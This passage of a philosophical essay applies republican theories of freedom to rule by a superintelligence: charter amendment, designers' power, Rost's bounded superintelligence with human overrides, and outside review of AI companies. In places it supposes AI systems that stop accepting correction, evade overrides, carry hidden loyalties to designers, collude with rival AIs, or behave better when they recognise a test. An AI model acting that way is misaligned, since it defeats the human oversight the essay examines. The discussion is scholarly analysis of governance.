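But the proof would concern a formula, and somebody would have to translate "free speech" into that formula. A first attempt might be that the ruler never deletes a message in transit. A ruler could satisfy this and still delay the message for forty years, bury it among a million others, or talk the sender out of writing it. The charter's drafters could add conditions against these tricks, but only against the ones they had thought of. They would also have to decide whether "message" covers a song, a banner or a signal between brain implants.

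The checker can confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the real world or that the theorem captures what people wanted when they asked for free speech. Proof therefore helps much more with establishing whether the ruler will keep to the formula than with deciding what the formula should be. People will want to revise the formula as they discover what they left out, so someone needs the power to amend it.

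### Who may amend the charter

To see why amendment matters, suppose a charter has fifty clauses, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of becoming seriously harmful, either because the world has changed or because a drafting mistake has come to light. After a century, about five clauses will on average have gone bad, and the chance that all fifty are still sound is under 1%. After a thousand years, about thirty-two will have gone bad. For only about one clause to go bad in a million years, the annual risk for each would have to be around one in fifty million. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but nobody has written rules with a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in fifty million.

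| Who can amend the charter | A clause turns out to be harmful | The ruler wants to drop a clause | A majority wants to drop a minority's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | The harm continues, unless the ruler reinterprets the clause | It cannot, except by reinterpretation | It cannot |
| The ruler | The ruler can correct it | It can | It must persuade the ruler |
| The people | The people can correct it | It must persuade the people | It can |

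A charter that no one can amend protects people from the ruler and from each other, but it leaves them dependent on its drafters' foresight. It also puts growing pressure on the interpreter. When a clause does obvious harm and nobody can repeal it, a benevolent ruler will look hard for a reading that avoids the harm. A strict ban on creative readings would prevent this, but people would then have to live with the harm.

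If the ruler can amend the charter, it can correct mistakes quickly and probably well. But the charter's limits then last only as long as the ruler wants them to, as those in the Prussian code did. Requiring ten years' notice of every change would give people time to prepare, but after that they could only comply.

Only the power to amend the charter gives the people the kind of control Pettit asks for. The ruler must therefore be unable to want to obstruct an amendment, even one it thinks foolish. A hardwired duty to accept amendments lets the people living under the charter add liberties its authors missed, which a hardwired list of liberties does not.

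"The people" has to include everyone. In AI 2027, an Oversight Committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president, must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. The members wonder whether they could rewrite it to balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" includes foreigners, but mostly avoid the question. To anyone outside the committee, the Spec looks much like a charter that the ruler can amend, except that the rulers are human.

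Amendment by majority vote would put minorities at risk, and a superintelligence would make the risk worse. When a human government passes a law against an unpopular religion, some police officers choose not to enforce it and some neighbours hide people in their homes. A superintelligence that had to enforce every amendment would find the people in hiding. So the people's power to amend would need limits, such as a rule that no amendment may take a basic liberty from some people and leave it to others. Under Germany's 1949 constitution, parliament can amend most provisions by a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but it can never abandon a few principles, among them human dignity and democracy.

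Any permanent clause brings back the danger of permanent mistakes, and the people who write the first charter will know less about living under a superintelligence than anyone after them. That is a good reason to keep the permanent part short. Rodriguez and Cox write in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo that Plan A would spend the decade before superintelligence on "keeping the whole thing reversible", among other aims. Consensus-1, by contrast, makes its treaty unchangeable from the start.

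The people's votes would also have to be their own. Near the end of the slowdown story in AI 2027, some people want to ask the latest superintelligence how humanity should live. Others refuse, because it could so easily persuade everyone of its own vision that it would in effect be deciding for them. A ruler allowed to campaign for amendments could probably get the ones it wanted, but if it had to keep silent, voters would lose the adviser most likely to notice that an amendment would be a disaster. The charter might let it answer questions but not campaign, though somebody would then have to decide what counts as campaigning.

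Even without a campaign, a contented population might vote to give the ruler the power to amend the charter, on the reasonable ground that it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Kant would forbid this, since he thought nobody could sign away their freedom. A charter that followed him would contain at least one clause the people could never repeal.

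## The designers who fixed the ruler's values

Somebody has to write the clauses that nobody can repeal and decide what the ruler will care about. People living under a superintelligence might suspect that its designers were their real masters. C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, made a general version of this accusation in *The Abolition of Man* (1943).

### Lewis's conditioners

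Lewis considers the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Anyone who can pay may use them, but the people who make them, sell them or permit their sale can withhold them. Buying a flight gives someone no more power of his own than paying another person to carry him. Aeroplanes also drop bombs on people, the wireless carries propaganda to them, and contraception lets one generation decide who will be born into the next. Lewis concludes that "Man's power over Nature" is really a power some people have over others, with nature as its instrument.

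Lewis thinks public ownership would not change this, because it would only give the power to a majority or, in practice, to a government. Any long-term use of the power would also let earlier generations control later ones. He imagines an age that learns to make its descendants whatever it pleases. Those descendants inherit wonderful machines, but they are weaker than their ancestors, who have already decided how the machines will be used. Even within the age that holds this power, a few hundred "conditioners" choose for billions of people.

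Lewis then argues that the conditioners could not be guided by duty. They know how to produce a sense of duty in people and must decide whether to keep producing it. The same is true of every other standard they might use, so they would act on whichever impulse was strongest, and later generations could only hope that those impulses were kind. This is the weaker part of his case. A woman who learns which hormones make her love her baby doesn't usually stop loving it, and engineers who know how to train honesty into a machine can still value honesty themselves.

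Lewis's point about power holds even if the Conditioners have excellent values, because they would still be choosing for everyone else. He thinks rule can avoid being tyranny only if rulers and ruled believe in a moral law above them both. Pettit would want the ruled to have some way of holding their rulers to that law. Frederick the Great's subjects had no way to do this, however seriously he took his duty.

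Lewis's conditioners also shape what people want, whereas the designers of a superintelligence need only shape the ruler. Its subjects could hate its values and, under a charter that allowed dissent, say so. They could object more easily than the people Lewis describes, but they would have no more power to change how they are ruled.

### Designers who keep the keys and designers who give them up

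Pettit counts an agent as a master only if it already has the power to interfere and knows it has that power. Whether the designers are masters therefore depends on what they can still do once the ruler is in charge, not on how much they influenced the ruler beforehand.

Suppose twelve people at a company choose a superintelligence's values and can retrain it whenever eight of them agree. They dominate everyone, even if they are admirable people who never use this power. The ruler is then more like a plantation overseer than a king, since an overseer has power over the slaves but the owner can replace him. None of the twelve is a master alone, because each needs seven others, but together they are, because they can meet and decide. Pettit contrasts bodies like this, which can make new plans, with teams that can carry out only the plans they already have. Drivers, for example, jointly avoid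 collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists.

Suppose the twelve designers destroy their means of retraining the ruler. If they built it to care about their wishes, an email from them might change its behavior as much as retraining would. So we need to ask both who can retrain the ruler and whether it would act differently if its designers changed their minds.

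| The designers' position | Can they change what the ruler does? | Who has power over its subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| They can retrain it | Yes | The designers, and the ruler as their overseer |
| They cannot retrain it, but it does what they ask | Yes | The designers, and the ruler as their overseer |
| They cannot retrain it, and it treats them like anyone else | No | The ruler |
| They have left a way in that nobody knows about | Not until somebody finds it | The ruler, until then |
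| They are dead | No | The ruler |

The fourth row follows from Pettit's requirement that agents know about their power, and it is a little uncomfortable. An engineer who has forgotten an old password that still works is nobody's master, but she becomes everybody's master when she finds it written down. Pettit can say that she was only a risk to people before she found it, and that this risk is still a good reason to look for such passwords.

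Designers who truly gave up their power would no longer dominate anyone, but their subjects could still have a complaint against them. Under coverture, a father who pressed his daughter into marriage might have no say over her afterwards, but he would have used his power one last time to make her husband her master. Twelve designers who install a ruler and retire have done much the same to everybody. It is better that they retire, since people then have one master instead of two, but this does not restore people's freedom.

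### Whether the dead can be masters

Unless the ruler can keep its designers alive indefinitely, they will eventually die, and their values will stay in force. Philosophers disagree about whether one generation can dominate another that it never meets. Patrick Taylor Smith has argued that people alive now dominate future generations through climate change. Katz (2017), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, concludes that such claims are coherent only for those who define domination, and explain what is wrong with it, differently from Pettit and Lovett.

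Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, argues that the dead cannot rule the living because they cannot enforce their laws. He compares generations with countries. France applies some of its criminal law to French citizens abroad, and it can do so because an offender may return to France or own a house there that the authorities can seize. Nobody can travel between generations that do not overlap. If Armenia passed a law today requiring a special commemoration of the genocide in 2115, and Armenians repealed it in 2114, today's legislators could do nothing. They can leave rules to their descendants, but Gosseries does not count that as ruling them. He quotes the political theorist Ludvig Beckman, who wrote in 2013 that "only the future can enforce the law on the future".

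Real generations do overlap. In a later work, Gosseries says that today's decisions do govern future people, which Beckman (2025) disputes in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can subject the living to their laws through intermediaries. This happens when lawmakers mean to guide later generations, and later officials treat the inherited laws as binding and have the power to enforce them. A judge who applies an eighteenth-century clause because it is in the constitution acts for the people who wrote it, much as an executor acts for the person who wrote a will.

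Gosseries relies on the fact that later people can always repeal a rule or stop enforcing it. They could not do so if the enforcer were a superintelligence with fixed values that was stronger than all of them and could not want to stop. It would also be a more faithful intermediary than a succession of human judges. So the usual reason for thinking that the dead cannot rule the living would no longer hold.

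It still would not follow that the dead designers were masters, any more than the dead people who wrote the midnight curfew were. They cannot turn hostile, and nobody has to keep them in a good mood. The subjects live under the ruler's power, which it uses as the designers chose. This description seems right, but the subjects have little reason to find it comforting, because dead designers cannot relent as a slave owner might.

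### Constitutions that are hard to change

Thomas Jefferson worried about something similar in 1789, a year after the states ratified the United States Constitution. He wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after nineteen years unless people chose to renew it. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as rules, so the living owe them something, and that nobody could rely on property or contracts if all the laws were about to expire.

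Madison was right about the inconvenience, and he could also have cited the origin of his own constitution. The Articles of Confederation, which it replaced, declared the union perpetual and required every state legislature to agree to any change. The drafters of 1787 wrote that the new constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Pettit cites this episode in a note, where he says that a people's being able to go outside its constitution in this way doesn't mean it already has a power to do so, but that it might come to have one.

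People can always set aside a human constitution. Its framers can require enormous majorities for amendments and forbid some amendments entirely, but those rules hold only while enough living people take them seriously. Under a ruler that nobody could resist, no later generation could start over as the Americans did in 1787. The ruler's designers might deliberate for less time than a constitution's framers, yet they would bind later generations far more tightly than Jefferson feared a constitution could.

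### How much the designers would really decide

Lewis assumes that the conditioners get what they want, but they might not if the ruler were much more intelligent than they were. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve the ants' interests as the ants understood them. The chapter consists largely of short memoirs by these humans.

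In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, because those are tasks ants can grasp. The humans have never studied disease, so when one kills the colonies, they carry on as before. In another memoir, the ants have given humans a sense of satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so the humans breed anteaters to kill, raising them on vast farms and releasing them beside the colonies. In a later memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. After some controversy, it has decided that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

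Conitzer worries that human concepts may be too limited to guide a superintelligence. That would weaken the charge that designers are masters. If they told the ruler to promote "flourishing" and it had to decide what flourishing meant for beings with many options they had never imagined, most of its decisions would reflect its own judgment. The designers would have had enormous influence but very little control. Conitzer doubts that there is even an answer to what ants would want about such things, and suggests that the Council might act on its own view of what is good for them. Neither the ants nor anyone who had once instructed the humans would then be making the decisions.

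The designers are still responsible for much that they don't control, just as a person who shouts on a snowy mountain is responsible for the avalanche she sets off. But their limited control makes Lewis's picture of a few hundred people settling the whole future seem too simple, and it leaves more of the power with the ruler.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in May 2024, gives some idea of how such choices are made. It describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, including which instructions a model should follow when a developer and a user disagree, and what it should refuse to do no matter who asks.

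OpenAI's employees write the document. Outsiders may comment on it, and in 2025 the company surveyed more than a thousand people in various countries, compared their views with the text, and adopted some but not all of the changes this suggested. Anyone may freely copy and adapt the text, but doing so doesn't change how OpenAI trains its models. In a 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that humanity should be in control of how AI behaviour is shaped, but the company itself decides what the document contains.

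OpenAI is therefore in the position of designers who can still retrain the system. Calling this domination of its users would be an exaggeration, because they can switch to a competitor, legislators can restrict the company, and its models do not govern anybody. If a model did govern, and nobody could switch or legislate, the same arrangement would let the company's staff write everyone's constitution.

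Designers usually call a system that meets their goals "aligned", a word that tends to hide the question of whose values the system follows. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. LaCroix uses a framework from economics in which a "principal" delegates a task to an "agent" who may not do what the principal wants. LaCroix finds three sources of trouble with AI: a system's formal objective may not match what people want, people may be unable to see or check what the system is doing, and the people concerned may want different things.

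A system might perform almost perfectly, hide nothing, and still serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which police use software trained on biased arrest records to decide where to look for crime. The people it affects most are the least able to get it corrected. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem that engineers cannot solve once and for all, and that institutions must decide who sets the objectives and how affected communities can contest them.

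LaCroix is discussing existing systems, but asking "for whom?" also reveals a gap in the idea of a friendly superintelligence. Such a ruler could be perfectly aligned with its designers, who might sincerely believe that what they wanted was good for everyone.

### A few people with a loyal machine

Designers may not be sincere. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, as Zedlitz did when Frederick ordered him to have the judges in the Arnold case sentenced. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would not need people who might refuse.

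The report describes three dangers. The head of a company or a state might openly build AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone might hide a loyalty in systems that appeared to serve the public, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they helped build. Finally, a few people might get exclusive use of abilities, such as planning strategy or developing weapons, that nobody else could match.

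A hidden loyalty is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to be ruled by a benevolent machine. The ruler could follow its published charter for decades, and be as kind as promised, while its designer could still redirect it with a single command. If the test of mastery is whether the ruler would act differently if the designer changed his mind, the designer would have been everyone's master throughout that time.

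In all these cases, human masters use the machine as a weapon. This makes the republican objection easier to accept, because few people who are tempted by the rule of a wise superintelligence are equally tempted by the rule of its developer's chief executive. But the two kinds of rule can't be separated entirely, since anyone who builds a machine that can govern everyone must at some stage control a system powerful enough to conquer them.

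### Asking the public

An obvious remedy is to let more people choose the values. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the principles that won broad support. The organizers still decided which proposals were irrelevant or repetitive, how much agreement was enough, and how to word the final principles.

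Better procedures could reduce the organizers' discretion. If every adult on earth voted on the ruler's values, the count were honest, and engineers installed exactly what the majority chose, no small group of designers would have power over everyone else. That would be a great improvement, and a ruler whose values came from billions of people would be less likely to overlook what mattered to most of them.

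But once the vote is over, the voters are in the same position as the twelve designers who destroyed their keys. Neither the losing side nor voters who change their minds can ever reverse the result. The world's median age is a little over thirty, so within about fifteen years half the people alive would be people who were too young to vote or not yet born when the vote was held, unless the ruler greatly lengthened lives or people stopped having children. Lewis had foreseen that public control would leave majorities with power over minorities and earlier generations with power over later ones.

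Representatives could speak for future people during the vote. Beckman argues that representatives can sometimes be legitimate by democratic standards even if the people they represent never authorized them, so appointing a few would not be absurd. They might well persuade the voters to choose better values, but they could not give future people any control over the ruler, because their role would also end with the vote.

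A single round of public input, however large, therefore only adds more designers. Public input would do more if people could keep revising the values, as they could under a charter they had the power to amend. A thousand people in a survey have less power than a much smaller group that can make the company change course next year.

### Parents and founders

A defender of the designers can reply that everyone is shaped by people they did not choose. Parents give their children a language, a religion and a sense of humor, and founders leave countries with laws and borders. If this does not make parents and founders masters, choosing a ruler's values does not seem to make the designers masters either.

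Lewis has two answers. First, older teachers passed on a morality that they thought bound them too, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly", whereas the conditioners would invent one for other people. Second, the older teachers mostly failed. Plato wanted the state to bring up infants, and John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, but mothers, nurses and children were too obstinate to cooperate. The first answer does not apply to designers who give the ruler values they live by. The second is more useful, because obstinacy would give people little protection against a superintelligence.

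A republican can say that parents have real power over small children, that the law should limit it, and that it ends when the children grow up. A grown daughter may keep her parents' religion or leave it, and if she leaves, they may be sad but cannot stop her. The comparison with the designers would be closer if her parents had hired an immortal guardian, stronger than any court, to run her town by their principles forever. Most people would then think that the parents had gone too far, even if the principles were good and the guardian was patient with her.

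The reply is right that designers cannot avoid shaping later generations, since a ruler must have some values and leaving them to chance would be reckless. Those generations cannot fairly complain that somebody chose the values, but they can complain that the designers made the choice irreversible. The designers could have avoided that only by building a weaker ruler or none.

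## A superintelligence with limited powers that humans may override

A superintelligence with limited powers might govern only a few matters, answer to human institutions that could overrule it, and lose its powers unless people renewed them. This is closer to what republicans want than a kind ruler or one bound by a fixed charter, because they think power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest it. Tony Rost, who directs an organization that studies how humans might govern far more capable AI systems, has worked out such a case in detail and concludes that the machine would still dominate people.

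### What Pettit asks of popular control

Because citizens disagree, no arrangement could make every law a command that each of them gives himself. Pettit asks only that citizens control the state together, on terms that protect each of them. They do this partly by electing officials and scrutinizing other appointments, and partly by contesting what the government does in the courts, the media and the streets. One person can bring a challenge in the people's name, whatever her chances of winning, as long as others accept that she is entitled to.

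This control has to be effective, so officials must not be free to decide whether to give way. Kolodny's remedies place similar demands on officials, but Pettit suspects that Kolodny treats these as moral ideals that officials might meet voluntarily. Pettit wants the constitution to force officials to behave well, and he wants citizens to uphold that constitution. Sparrow's phrase "hostage to reason" expresses much the same demand.

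People must also share control equally, which takes more than equal votes. On the formal account Kolodny thinks best, two people have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the result, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He admits that a minority that always loses, or voters in a gerrymandered district, could have equal influence in this sense.

Pettit uses the tough-luck test to judge whether people's control is strong and equal enough. Suppose, as in his prison example, that a city builds a prison at the end of a woman's street over her objections. She has good reason to blame bad luck rather than ill will if, for example, the city compared ten sites by land price and distance from the courts, published the figures, heard objections and let a judge review the choice. The decision can pass the test even if a planner who disliked her street was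 delighted, provided the system would have put the prison there without him. It can also pass if she wrongly blames spite, and she may keep campaigning to have the prison moved.

People can often check whether bad luck is a plausible explanation. If a city has ten districts and places five unwanted facilities, such as prisons and motorways, by criteria that favour no district, the chance that all five end up in the same one is 1 in 10,000. Residents of a district that gets all five should suspect something other than bad luck. They might discover that the city always picks the cheapest land, and could then contest that rule. But they need to be able to estimate what the system would have done without ill will towards them.

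### Rost's bounded superintelligence

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of good government take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. To find out what happens without that assumption, he imagines an arrangement that meets five conditions:

1. An artificial system that is far more capable than any human or human institution, across a broad range of matters relevant to government, has a defined role within a government of several levels.
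2. A constitution confines its authority to a specified domain, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not delegated to it.
4. Human institutions have constitutional means to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve its role.
5. They must periodically reauthorize the arrangement.

Rost isn't proposing that anyone build this superintelligence. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds don't depend on it being hostile. He applies six tests to it and illustrates each with a human institution whose overseers know less than the institution does, but not hopelessly less.

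| Test | What has to be true | Human comparison | Rost's verdict on the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Its authority has a justification that citizens can assess | A sentencing program in Wisconsin | Fails, and fixing it needs new theory |
| Accountability | It discloses its reasoning, has to justify its decisions and can face sanctions | Independent central banks | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
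| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and direct what it does | The European Commission | Fails, and fixing it needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
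| Resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Each test states a necessary condition, so failing one is enough to rule out a proposal. Rost argues that with a superintelligence the safeguards also weaken together, because they all rely on overseers who can judge how well it is doing. With a central bank, one safeguard can make up for another. Even if the bank explains itself badly, legislators with economists on their staff can still see whether it has met its inflation target, and can replace its governor if it hasn't.

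Better technology might solve some of this. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a program called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, with warnings about its limits, although its developer kept the method secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could have understood if the company had published it. Rost calls this lack of access opacity, and distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people have full access to the reasoning and still cannot follow it. He expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because one that had to reason in ways humans could follow would lose its advantage over them. That is probably too strong, since people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found themselves. A machine might discover a drug that no chemist would have thought of, and doctors could still test it on patients.

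Rost argues that non-domination fails because the machine's power comes from its being more capable than humans. When a human institution has too much power, republicans recommend replacing its officials, narrowing its mandate or strengthening its overseers, but none of these closes the gap in ability. People also couldn't contest the machine's arbitrary acts without recognizing them as arbitrary, which they couldn't do if they were unable to judge its reasons. Rost thinks Pettit's theory has no answer to this, because Pettit designed it for rulers whose subjects could understand them.

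This seems only partly right, because people can control something without understanding it. A patient who cannot follow her surgeon's reasoning can still refuse the operation. If humans could reliably switch the machine off, it could not interfere with them at will, however little they understood it. Rost says engineers might one day build a machine that accepts correction, so he ought to grant that doing so would also remove much of the domination. But people would still struggle to know when to refuse, just as the patient can turn down any operation but can't tell which ones she should. Pettit wants people to set the direction of government as well as be able to stop it.

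Rost considers the obvious objection that his result is rigged. He took his tests from democratic and republican theory, which assume that citizens can follow and challenge what their rulers do, and applied them to a machine he had defined as beyond their understanding. He replies that not everything fails his tests, since central banks largely pass on accountability and the sentencing program only partly fails on legitimacy. He adds that each time the machine fails a test, we should ask whether the fault lies with the machine or the theory.

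The fact that the tests can sort human institutions does not show that any superintelligence could pass them. Rost also defines a gap in ability as "radical" when it is wide enough to stop the usual kinds of oversight from working, so it is true by definition that they fail when the gap is radical. Rost is also willing to blame the theory, which is a better reply because it makes the result a finding about Pettit's assumptions rather than about every possible machine. It is still an open question whether a particular machine would be that far beyond its overseers in the job they had given it.

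### The duck seller's appeal

Suppose a superintelligence's only mandate is to prevent epidemics. It orders a town to close its live poultry market permanently because it estimates a 1 in 500 chance each year that the market will start an epidemic. A trader who has sold ducks there for twenty years wants the order reversed, and a human panel can overrule the superintelligence.

To contest a decision, she first has to know that it was made. She learned of this one from the written order, but a superintelligence could have got rid of the market without an order. It could have adjusted inspection fees and feed rules until the traders gave up one by one, and she would have blamed the economy. The constitution could require the machine to publish all its decisions, but it might make millions a day, and someone would have to work out which of them had ruined her.

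Next she needs evidence. Her vet finds nothing wrong with the ducks, but the order was not based on any duck being sick. Even if the machine is right, the market has a 98% chance of going ten years without starting an epidemic, so ten quiet years would be almost no evidence that it is safe. Watching a thousand such markets for ten years would provide much better evidence, but if the machine is right, people should expect about twenty epidemics. And if the machine closes all the markets and no epidemic follows, people will not know whether the closures prevented one. Rost argues more generally that a superintelligence may change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without it.

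At the hearing, the panel has to decide whether to believe the trader or the machine. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of contested cases, and the panel judges correctly 60% of the time. In a thousand cases, the panel would overturn six of the ten bad decisions and 396 of the 990 good ones. Panel members who knew these figures would sensibly stop overturning anything. The trader would still have her right of appeal, but it would be worth little because the machine is so much more accurate than the panel.

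She would do better to accept the machine's figure and argue that the risk is worth taking. People allow cars even though cars kill people every day. The panel doesn't have to be cleverer than the machine to decide how much risk is acceptable, though people in other towns, who would share the risk, should have a say too. But the panel needs to know the alternatives, and the machine would probably draw up the list. It might leave out an option such as a vaccine for ducks. Pettit counts that kind of agenda-setting as removing an option, so the machine could interfere with the panel while advising it.

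Even if the trader wins, the override is real only if the market reopens against the machine's judgment, and Rost finds fault with each of the usual ways of ensuring this. The machine might comply because it values being corrected, but then people are relying on its values. Engineers might build it so that it could not evade an override, but nobody has shown how to do that for a superintelligence. A machine too weak to resist would not be the one he described. Rost leaves open the possibility that the machine might conclude on its own that it governs better when people trust it to accept correction. That would not satisfy a republican, because the machine could also conclude that it should no longer accept correction.

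People may be unable to use an override in practice even if the machine obeys every order. After it has managed epidemics for thirty years, the human epidemiologists will have retired, and there may be no trained replacements. Suspending the machine would then mean facing the next epidemic without help, and people voting on whether to renew its powers would be choosing between the machine and disaster. They could avoid this by keeping a human agency trained and giving it the work for one month a year, though they would be less safe during that month.

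Human institutions also have overrides that look stronger than they are. Under the EU's "yellow card" procedure, national parliaments can object that a proposed law deals with something the EU should leave to its members. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to take collective action, such as strikes, and the European Commission withdrew it. But as Rost points out, the Commission could have kept the proposal. It said it withdrew the proposal because national governments didn't support it enough, not because the parliaments were right.

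A written override procedure still has some value. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant's subjects could bring him down just by ceasing to support him. Pettit replies that they cannot, because they have no shared plan and so none of them can count on the others. A constitutional override would at least give people a shared plan for stopping the machine.

### Rival AIs, advocates and measurable results

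Rost suggests that any workable version would need several AIs that check one another. People might not follow the AIs' reasoning, but they could see when the AIs disagreed. Another AI might also point out a flaw that people could recognize but would never have found themselves.

How much this helps depends on whether the AIs make different mistakes. Suppose each of three AIs misses 1% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only one error in a million. But if half of each AI's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss about one error in 200, which is 5,000 times as many. Shared blind spots seem likely if companies train their AIs on much the same text by similar methods. The AIs might also collude, as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027.

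Companies already use AI to review their claims about AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which the company's model, Claude, reviews the report's assessment of the risks from misaligned models. Claude may well catch mistakes that people missed, but it is not much of a rival to the company that trained it.

If AIs settled their disagreements among themselves, as in the machine-run institutions that Bales mentions, people would have no control, even if the AIs were truly independent. For people to have control, a human panel would have to decide the disputed cases. The panel would still find these cases hard, but having two expert arguments to compare would help.

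The duck seller might instead have an AI advocate as capable as the machine that closed her market. It could discover the duck vaccine and explain to the panel why the machine should have mentioned it. But she could not easily tell whether the advocate was doing its best for her, especially if the same company had built both machines. Someone could test advocates by planting mistakes for them to find, but an AI may recognize a test and behave better during it. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. And if richer traders could afford better advocates, people would not share control equally.

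She would therefore depend on the advocate, but this is much less dangerous than depending on a ruler. If the advocate is incompetent or disloyal, she may lose her case, but it cannot close her market, and she can replace it. This is an improvement, provided there are several independent advocates to choose from.

Rost also suggests confining the machine to work whose results people can assess. They could then judge its record without following its reasoning, much as anyone can look up whether a central bank has kept inflation down. This works best where results come quickly and failures are bearable. If a machine ran a city's traffic lights and the number of crashes doubled, people would soon know. It works less well for jobs like preventing epidemics, where failures are rare and terrible, but those are the jobs for which people would most want a superintelligence.

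People would also depend on whoever collected the figures. A machine trying to reduce recorded deaths could change how hospitals recorded them, so human statisticians would need to count deaths themselves. Rost adds that perhaps only the machine could tell whether a measure still captured what people cared about.

A superintelligence with a narrow mandate would still be able to act outside it, and the mandate may expand. Rost expects impressed legislatures to hand over more and more work. In a crisis, the machine might exceed its powers so successfully that people approved afterwards. The mandate's boundaries would also be vague, since preventing epidemics could involve regulating farms, then travel, then housing. Each of these steps might be sensible and have voters' support. A machine able to do only one job would avoid this problem, but it would not be a superintelligence.

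### How far people can contest AI companies now

No superintelligence governs anyone yet, but some republicans think AI companies already have too much unchecked power. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that those who develop and deploy AI in areas such as healthcare and public administration dominate the people it affects, because developers make the important decisions, technical limits make it hard to hold anyone accountable, and wider social structures leave people little power to challenge the results. Making a system explainable does not solve this, since a patient who learns why a program put her last in the queue is still last. Voluntary consultation doesn't solve it either, since developers can ignore what people say, and Maas calls instead for participation with "teeth".

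*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) makes a similar argument about social media and advertising, using Pettit's word "antipower" for the ability to hold the powerful to account. When a man used ChatGPT to create a chatbot to run for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access to end the campaign. That may have been sensible, but a private company was deciding who could stand for office. Hamilton does not think people can escape such power by deleting their accounts, because they will still be governed by politicians whom other users help to elect.

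Hamilton welcomes small gains in antipower, such as buttons that let people reject a kind of content or stop an app from tracking them. A republican should be cautious about these, since a company that adds a button can usually remove it. The EU's laws on digital services protect people better, because companies cannot repeal them. Hamilton wants more institutions that work across borders, as the companies do.

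Outside experts can also challenge what developers say about their own models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agrees, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, but they could speak freely only because Anthropic let them, like the staff of an indulgent employer.

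By the time that review appeared in October, Anthropic had begun giving METR employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). The terms of the reviews that followed in November allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, so the public has to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

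Such criticism can still have some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is understaffed, has close social ties to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. For a republican, the most important difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Amodei later wrote, in a reply to critics that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". Pettit also uses the image of antibodies,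 but applies it to laws.

Some American states now have such laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

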